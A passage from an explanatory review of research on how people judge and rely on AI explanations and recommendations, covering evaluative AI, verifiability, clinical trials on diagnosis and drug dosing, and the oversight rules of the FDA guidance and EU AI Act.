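The system compared the ship's route so far with the best route to each port. The more the ship deviated from the best route to a port, the less likely that port became. Alshehri and colleagues explain the method with a car that could be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. At first the evidence favours none of them. When the car turns right, the total weight for the park falls to −0.33. When it drives past the turning for the petrol station, the weight for the station falls from 0.26 to −0.11 in two steps, while the weight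 for the supermarket reaches 0.64. To keep the display short, the system shows only the observation with the highest weight in favour of a destination and the one that caused the largest drop.

One group saw this evidence for and against each port. The other two saw a predicted port with an explanation, either with or without the probabilities of all the ports. The system was right half the time. There were six scenarios, and the table shows in how many of them people with evidence had significantly better or worse Brier scores than each of the other groups:

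| Evidence compared with | Destination | Coast Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with probabilities | Better in 1, worse in 0 | Better in 2, worse in 0 |
| Prediction without probabilities | Better in 3, worse in 3 | Better in 1, worse in 2 |

Alshehri and colleagues emphasise that evidence helped in the harder scenarios. On the destination, evidence did better than predictions without probabilities in three of the four hard scenarios and worse in both easy ones. It did significantly better than predictions with probabilities in only one scenario. Showing how unsure the system is may therefore provide much of the benefit, even with a recommendation on the screen.

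For the destination, evidence reduced over-reliance compared with both kinds of prediction and increased under-reliance, as in the house-price experiment. For the Coast Guard decision, the researchers report no significant difference in over-reliance or under-reliance, though under-reliance was lower with evidence. People also found the explanations that came with a bare prediction more satisfying and complete than the evidence.

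The weaker results for the Coast Guard are unsurprising, because knowing where a ship is going is not enough to decide whether to stop it. In the experiment, sending the Coast Guard was typically the right action if illegal fishing was more than 50% likely. That threshold is appropriate when a wasted trip and a missed offender are equally bad. If missing an offender were four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%, and the same evidence would justify many more trips.

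The outage example has the same gap. Raising the loss from a mistaken rollback from 60 to 80 minutes made adding capacity the better repair, although the evidence about the cause had not changed.

### Linking evidence to actions with arguments

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure that includes actions. The structure comes from computational argumentation, a field that represents a debate as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument and each link between arguments has an initial weight between 0 and 1. A program calculates the final strength of each argument from its initial weight and the strengths of the arguments for and against it.

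The example has three layers. Symptoms such as a cough support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and the diagnoses support or attack treatments. A diagnosis is therefore both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence for or against the treatments. If every argument starts with a strength of 0.5 and every link has full weight, one established method gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, 0.31.

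Yin and colleagues argue that this has advantages over the weight of evidence. Findings can bear on other findings, and a user who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument and see the ranking change. In the outage example, customer complaints that only repeat the finding about the old servers could support it instead of counting separately against the release. The engineer could also add, as an argument against rolling back, that it would spoil 200 orders.

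Yin and colleagues list seven principles for a good ranking. For example, new evidence in favour of an option should never lower its rank, and options with identical evidence should rank equally. Several existing methods satisfy principles like these. They do not know whether those methods are robust, meaning that a small change in the evidence never causes a large change in the ranking. Robustness matters because many of the initial weights will be rough guesses.

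The numbers in the argument network are also harder to interpret. The weight of evidence comes from probabilities, which anyone with enough past cases can check. An initial weight in the network may stand for how severe a symptom is, how important an argument is or how confident someone is in it. A strength of 0.40 for antibiotics is neither the probability that they will work nor the expected loss from using them. To add the 200 spoiled orders, someone has to choose a number for how strongly they count against a rollback. The two managers disagreed about this same value judgement, and the network can record it but doesn't help anyone make it.

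Ranking the options also brings back some of what Miller wanted to avoid. Yin and colleagues say that the ranking reflects the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but a user in a hurry could easily treat the top treatment as a recommendation. Their paper sets out a research programme, and only experiments with users can show whether people would challenge the arguments or read only the top option.

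### Costs of leaving the choice open

Findings are mixed on whether showing evidence slows people down. Le and colleagues found no difference in decision time. In the ship experiment, people given predictions and probabilities took about 15% longer than people given evidence. Alshehri and colleagues think some participants may have used the evidence to confirm what they already believed without examining every option, in which case their faster decisions are not reassuring. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no difference in accuracy, but participants averaged 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

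People may also ignore the evidence. Miller acknowledges that his proposal, like the systems he criticises, assumes that people care what the machine has to offer. He hopes that they will engage more when they control what they see. Kornowicz (2024) independently tested one part of the framework in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, showing participants evidence for and against the options, and found no significant improvement in decisions. The house-price and ship studies had more favourable results, but Miller is an author of both, so they are not independent.

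The choice of options can steer people even when the evidence is accurate. Suppose the engineer adds a breakdown at the payment company to the list, with a probability of 0.2, and reduces the other two in proportion. A payment breakdown would also make the old servers fail with a probability of 0.9:

| Hypothesis | Probability before the finding | Probability after it | Weight of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
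| Faulty release | 0.48 | 0.09 | −2.20 |
| Overloaded database | 0.32 | 0.56 | +0.99 |
| Payment breakdown | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.76 |

When the list contained only two causes, the same finding raised the probability of an overloaded database to 0.86. An engineer with that list would have had strong evidence for an overloaded database and no hint that a third cause fitted equally well. Miller's shortlist has the same risk, because a doctor who looks only at the three highlighted diagnoses may never examine the right one if it is among the other four.

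The table can also mislead someone who compares the weights across rows. The finding is equally likely whether the database or the payment company is at fault, yet it has a higher weight for the database. The weights differ only because "not h" covers a different mixture of causes in each row. Miller suggests that systems could also show evidence for one hypothesis rather than another. Here that comparison would give ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, so the engineer would see that they need a different check to tell the two apart.

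Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. For decisions at scale, he accepts that recommendations may work best. An engineer in the middle of an outage meets the conditions on stakes and accountability but has very little time. The next day, when the shop has to decide whether to put the new version back online, the same engineer would have time to go through the evidence properly.

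## What people need in order to judge an explanation and its action

People who have to judge an explanation and its recommended action need enough knowledge of their own to tell good evidence from bad. Without it, an engineer who has time to go through the evidence the day after an outage can make little use of that time. People also need a way to check the answer without relying on the system, and they need to know where the system is uncertain or lacks information and which options it rejected. Finally, they need the time and authority to refuse.

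### Enough knowledge to test the reasons

A person who knows little about a subject can judge whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences of this in two experiments on skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in August 2026.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI system, which was right about ten of the twelve. One group saw only its prediction and its confidence. The others saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage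 points:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. These explanations produced the largest average gain because the AI was usually right, though the overall differences between the four groups were not significant. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would do worse than predictions alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. This calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement in the experiment came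 from recognising harmless moles.

The language model rarely invented a feature. More often it applied a real criterion, such as asymmetry, to a mole that met it only partly or unclearly. A dermatologist might notice this, but the participants had no way to.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by about 21.5 points. The gain was smallest with written explanations, 8.1 points less than with predictions alone, but this difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy.

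Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors. However, people who are right about one case in nine can't become much less accurate, so wrong predictions could have changed many of their answers without changing their scores. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. More of the students than the doctors were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. That supports the researchers' conclusion, but a student who couldn't name the diseases would also count as deferential.

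Expertise may change how people use an explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that experts compare it with what they already know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence. The doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. More people deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first. The increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people, but this was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Among doctors given written explanations, the increase was 19 points.

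#### Students and radiologists

Some medical knowledge is not always enough to judge an explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. All answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that the group with no explanations got 21% of the questions right, the group with correct explanations got 23%, and the group with plausible explanations for a wrong answer got 9%.

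If the questions had the usual four or five options, 21% is about what guessing would produce. These students had not begun their main clinical training and apparently knew too little to use even a correct explanation. But based on Solan's figures, students with misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Because the researchers wrote the misleading explanations to deceive, the trial shows how much harm a plausible error can do, but not how often real systems make one.

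*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these students, who worked unsupervised, with 372 senior students who used AI for a year, supervised by experienced clinicians. The senior students who used AI more reported later that they knew more about it, and those who reported knowing more also rated their critical thinking more highly. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for measuring diagnostic accuracy, but supervised practice is a plausible way for a hospital to supply the missing knowledge.

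Specialists can follow wrong advice too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases to each of 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Some had no AI, while the others had answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong or both right:

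| Format | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave the model's wrong diagnosis | Gave the model's right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% | 90% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 80% | 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. It may have, compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the short answer rejected wrong diagnoses just as often. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. An advantage remained after adjusting for this, but not in an analysis limited to cases the model got either right or wrong in every format. That analysis left out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference, so it is still unclear whether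 the reasoning itself helped.

A person's job title may not be enough to tell whether they will use explanations well. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when the clinicians saw a model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw the model's explanations, but this further improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Neither the clinicians' experience nor their earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out a link.

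An interface can supply some of the knowledge people need, for example by showing clearly asymmetric and clearly symmetric moles beside a claim that a mole is asymmetric. An organisation can choose reviewers who have done the task without AI, and test them on cases where the system is wrong before relying on them to catch its errors.

### A check that does not depend on the system

Even an expert can't always tell from an explanation whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze may take a long search, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted phrases in a film review are less useful, because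 the rest of the review may contradict them.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In five, the explanations allowed this, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In three others, the combination also did better, but people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The remaining 21 showed no such benefit. Fok and Weld presumably knew the outcomes when they sorted the results, which could have influenced borderline judgements. If they are right, explanations will also help least with the decisions where people most want help, because no explanation can show, for example, that a patient will recover.

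An explanation can give sound reasons for a wrong answer, and a person who spots a bad reason may reject an answer that is right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

#### The cost of checking

Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to check advice against something independent of it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh this time and effort against the benefit of a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking it.

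Five experiments with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where following the path is much easier than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell further when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted path, for instance, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". Over-reliance fell, too, when right answers earned more money. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

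These explanations had an unusual advantage because every wrong answer came with a visible error, such as a path through a wall. The explanation for a wrong diagnosis may contain no error that obvious.

Accepting advice unchecked can be reasonable. In the outage example, a check that always identified the cause would be worth up to 18 minutes, because it would reduce the expected loss from 30 minutes to 12. If the release were at fault in 95% of cases, a rollback would be wrong in the other 5% and would prolong each of those outages by 45 minutes. The check would then save 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 minutes on average, so a 3-minute check would waste time. As a system gets better, a check has to be quicker to be worth doing for every recommendation.

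#### Putting the evidence within reach

Putting the evidence on the same screen as the advice can make the advice easier to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third received neither.

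| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect these choices. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources 10 to 28% of the time. Participants who received no explanation were the most likely to open every document, so an explanation may lead some people to skip the evidence.

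Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Choosing more research also had no downside for the participants, whereas every delay causes problems for a journalist on deadline or an engineer dealing with an outage.

The documents were not fully independent of the system either, since they were the ones it had used, and a reader can't discover from them that a better source exists. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style and use of statistics. An interface should name its sources and make it easy to look beyond them. For the engineer, this means a direct connection to the old servers as well as the system's summary of the logs.

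A successful check tells people whether to accept an answer, but if they reject it they still have to find another. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both then get advice that is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, but Blake's reaches only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, even though both use the advice perfectly.

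### Where the system is uncertain or lacks information

People can't check every recommendation, so they need to know which ones are most worth checking. When they don't know, they tend to trust a system equally on easy and difficult cases, or judge it by how confident it sounds.

A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the system's certainty and its correctness varied separately, so its certainty was of little use for recognising errors. Yet people used the verdict more often when certainty was high (63% of the time) than when it was low (47%). They were sensible to consider the figure, but they had no way to know how little it meant here. A developer who displays such figures should also display how often past answers with similar figures were right.

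Even a calibrated figure is an average over many cases, and it can be badly wrong for an unusual one. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but errs in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues looked at individual photographs, they found that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A warning about atypical symptoms would help a doctor more than knowing that the AI's overall accuracy is 79%.

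Some limits are easier to state than to measure, such as which servers supplied the data and which causes the system considered. But the system can't list causes its developers never thought of, so users also need a way to report cases it handled badly, and someone has to turn those reports into warnings for other users.

### The options it rejected

Recommending an action means claiming that it is better than the alternatives, which people can't check by looking at one option. Fok and Weld imagine a maze where people must choose which of three exits has the shortest path. Highlighting the path to the recommended exit shows that it leads out, but not that the other paths are longer. They predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. For the same reason, an engineer deciding whether to roll back needs to see both the expected outage of 30 minutes for a rollback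 and the 36 minutes for adding capacity.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had operators direct simulated unmanned vehicles using software that proposed a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent, so an operator who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

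Each operator used three versions of the display. The simplest gave basic information about the plans, the next added the software's reasons, and the fullest also showed how uncertain the software was. The versions differed in what researchers call agent transparency, which is how well a display lets an operator follow what an automated agent intends, why, and what it expects to happen. Operators made better choices as transparency increased, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

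These results are evidence against the worry that more information always slows people down. They don't show how much the second plan helped, because every version included it. They also don't show whether the uncertainty information would help on its own, because operators never saw it without the reasons.

Listing alternatives can also backfire. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses repeated the model's wrong first choice more often than those who saw only one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The ranking may also matter, since the text gave reasons why the first diagnosis fit best and the others were less likely. The model may also have made errors on different cases when it gave a list, and these may have been harder to recognise.

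A better list would give the evidence for and against each option, as in evaluative AI, and include an entry for causes not on the list. The system could also ask for the user's own idea first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a similar proposal, based on the dermatology study, to have the user state a diagnosis before the system points out other conditions to consider. The study did not test that design.

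### Time and authority to refuse

A person who has found a good reason to reject a recommendation may still accept it if refusing takes too long or causes trouble at work. Unlike some of the maze players, workers rarely get a bonus for a right answer, and an employer that counts only cases per hour gives them a reason not to check.

Judging people by results alone can have the same effect. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on advice appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right at the time, their own judgment or the system's.

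In the outage example, the right decision can have a bad result. Suppose the engineer finds that the old servers are failing, overrules the system and adds capacity. This is the right decision, because the expected loss is 20 minutes, compared with 52.9 for a rollback. But in one such case out of seven, the release is at fault, and the outage lasts 50 minutes when a rollback would have ended it in 10. A manager who looked only at the result would blame the engineer for ignoring correct advice. After a few such reprimands, engineers would learn to do what the system recommends to avoid blame.

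To prevent this, the organisation can decide in advance who may overrule the system, and judge their decisions by the information they had at the time. An interface can help by making refusing as quick as accepting, and by recording the reason in a line or two. If accepting takes one click and refusing requires a form, the design favours acceptance however good the explanation is. It is harder to give people enough time in an emergency, but a second person could do the check while the engineer prepares both repairs.

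### What the rules require

Official rules cover some of these needs. In the United States, certain decision-support software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance revised in January 2026. If software doesn't meet these conditions, the agency may regulate it as a device. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients or systems that analyse medical images, like those in the skin and radiology experiments.

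A doctor might review the basis of a recommendation, including which inputs and studies the program used, and still have no way to tell whether the diagnosis is right for this patient. The agency also relaxed its position on alternatives in the 2026 revision. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The doctor then depends on the developer's judgement that no other option was appropriate.

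Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

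Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

| Need | US exemption | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | User must be a health professional | Competence and training |
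| Independent check | Review of the basis for the recommendation | Not required explicitly |
| Uncertainty and blind spots | Part of the information needed for that review | Capacities and limitations |
| Rejected options | Single recommendation acceptable in some cases | Not required explicitly |
| Time and authority | User must not have to rely primarily on the software | Power to override, and authority to do so |

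A developer could therefore meet the European requirements with a system that shows one answer, a clear account of its limitations and a button to reject it. The person in charge could reject the answer but might have no good way to decide when to do so.

### A checklist for the outage

Neither set of rules is likely to cover an online shop's repair tool, but the shop can ask the same questions before it relies on one:

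1. Does the engineer know enough to judge the reasons? They should be able to say why a faulty release would seldom affect servers that still run the old version. If they can't, the shop needs to have someone on call who can.
2. Can the engineer check the diagnosis without the system? Looking at the old servers directly takes only 3 minutes and saves far more than that on average.
3. Does the screen show what the recommendation depends on? It should give the probability of 0.6, the threshold of 0.53 at which the advice would change, and the servers that supplied the data.
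4. Can the engineer see and add alternatives? The 36 minutes for adding capacity should appear beside the 30 for rolling back, with a way to enter a breakdown at the payment company.
5. Can the engineer refuse in time? If the old servers are failing, adding capacity saves about 33 minutes compared with a rollback. A rule that the engineer must first get a manager's approval would cancel the whole benefit if the manager took that long to answer.

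## How doctors respond to explained treatment recommendations

An engineer who doubts a recommended rollback can prepare it and check the old servers before starting it. Doctors have even more options between accepting and refusing a recommendation, because they can change a treatment's drug, dose and timing separately. Most medical experiments on AI advice don't measure these partial responses, because they ask for a diagnosis and score it as right or wrong.

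Fewer experiments have asked doctors to choose treatments. Most used vignettes, in which a doctor reads about a patient on a screen and decides what to prescribe. One used a mannequin in a mock hospital room. No patient received the drugs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how doctors behave on real wards.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), or both. Badly wrong doses of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, and doctors' prescriptions vary widely.

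Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for the coming hour. Each doctor saw 16 patients taken from hospital records, the first four for practice. For the other twelve, the doctor had the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions:

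- the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the doses that a program called the AI Clinician recommended
- the same kind of recommendation with an explanation.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs, test results and other data. For each group, it estimates from past records which of 25 dose combinations gave patients the best chance of survival. Three of the study's five authors had helped build the system.

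The table shows how far each addition moved the doses, compared with those of doctors who saw the same patients with no addition:

| Addition | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

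The AI's advice significantly changed the doses of both drugs, with or without an explanation. The researchers did not correct for making six comparisons, but three of these four results would still be significant after a strict correction. The figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much the doses changed, not how close they came to the recommendation.

Other doctors' doses had no significant effect, but that does not show that doctors listen to a program more than to colleagues. The difference in fluid was only 20 ml per hour, and the two kinds of advice differed in content. Other doctors' doses were probably closer to what the participants would have prescribed anyway, so the participants had less reason to change their prescriptions.

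Prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was higher than the usual one, and less when it was lower. This may be partly because a dose can't fall below zero. A hospital that buys such a program to standardise treatment could find that it makes prescriptions less consistent for some patients.

### An explanation that left out the dose

Adding an explanation made almost no difference to the doses doctors chose. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient came closest to the average of their group. It therefore justified only the program's first step, placing the patient in a group, and gave no reason to think the recommended dose would help that group. Some doctors also said the listed features made little physiological sense. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without the explanation, which suggests that they did not study it for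 long.

The measure could also have missed a benefit, because a good explanation should make a doctor more willing to accept a good dose and less willing to accept a bad one, and these effects could cancel out in an average. To separate them, the researchers would have had to know which doses were good.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Members of the same group avoided this problem by inventing some recommendations that most specialists would consider dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, where a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed both drugs, saw recommended doses on a large screen and then prescribed again. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a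 steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors then said whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract reports 92% instead of 83% because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

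Asking for help was an important safeguard. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked more often than the others (70% against 28%). A hospital where junior doctors work at night without a senior colleague to call would lose much of this protection.

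For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had first rejected.

The 83% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary mistakes, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. The doctors also had no other patients waiting and knew that nobody had yet tested the program on current patients. The 29% is harder to interpret, because a safe dose is not necessarily the best one. Some doctors may have been too suspicious, but others could reasonably have preferred their own dose.

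### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used these data in a 2024 companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, to examine whether explanations had helped the doctors recognise unsafe advice. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

Four explanations appeared around each recommendation. One described in words how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. The other two showed the five most important inputs and the three past cases that had most influenced the program.

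Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, which was not a clear difference. According to Festor and colleagues, the doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. The doctors seem to have recognised an extreme dose by comparing it with what they already knew about the patient.

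These results can't show that good explanations fail to protect doctors. The study had too few participants to detect a moderate effect, and the rise from 75 to 94 is about 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen. More importantly, each patient came with the same four explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who read them carefully would have found no flaw that appeared only with the unsafe dose. A fair test would need explanations that reflect how the program reached each recommendation, including the bad ones.

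### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Choosing an antidepressant is less urgent but similarly uncertain. A third of patients do not recover after trying up to four drugs. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose drugs for patients described in vignettes. For each patient, five specialists had rated each of 24 antidepressants as a best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice.

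Each clinician judged five cases alone and twelve with a simulated AI system, which listed five drugs and highlighted the first. In eight of the twelve cases, the highlighted drug was one of the best choices. In the other four, it was a bad choice, such as a drug unsuitable for someone with heart disease. The remaining drugs on the list were always reasonable.

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with the system. If they had always chosen the highlighted drug, they would have scored 0.667. Good recommendations raised the score to 0.384, which was not a significant gain. Bad ones lowered it significantly, to 0.299. The score would fall by that much if about one clinician in six switched from an average choice to the bad drug.

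Clinicians mostly ignored the system's good advice but followed its bad advice often enough to do harm. A more accurate system would not have helped much. If clinicians had responded the same way to a system that was right nine times in ten, their average score would have been about 0.376.

The system's recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four relevant facts from the patient's history, and the heuristic explanation consisted of prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

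| Explanation | Score with a good recommendation | Score with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

With bad recommendations, only the feature-based explanation led to scores significantly below those of clinicians working alone. These scores were not significantly lower than those for a bad recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the explanation itself caused the harm. It may have, because a list of true facts about a patient can make any drug look carefully chosen. A prescribing rule at least includes a claim about the drug that the doctor can check, though its apparent advantage here could be due to chance.

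The specialists' ratings are also only a proxy for patient outcomes. A clinician who chose a drug the panel rated as fair might have had good reasons.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Scores of this kind show which drug a clinician chose but little about how they used the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients with sepsis in vignettes. For three of the patients, the clinicians received advice from a version of the AI Clinician. The researchers had picked moments when this advice differed from what doctors most often did for similar patients.

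In Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians* (2023), Sivaraman recalls that the team expected clinicians either to let the AI decide or to ignore it. They found four patterns instead:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed or rejected others |
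| Consider | 3 | They either followed the whole recommendation or overruled it |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted some part of it in every decision |

Clinicians who negotiated often accepted one drug and not the other. One clinician was ready to start a vasopressor as the program recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Others accepted the drug but questioned the amount. The program's fluid doses were often very small, and one clinician compared 75 ml over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient. Another was glad to adopt a dose when it looked reasonable, because that left one fewer decision to make.

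Clinicians also changed the timing of treatment. One agreed with a low dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and start the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to check at the bedside whether more fluid would help, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound. The program had no data from such checks. A quick check could resolve the disagreement, as with the engineer's old servers.

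The advice had no influence on half of the negotiators' 36 decisions. Negotiators were more open to it when the patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse.

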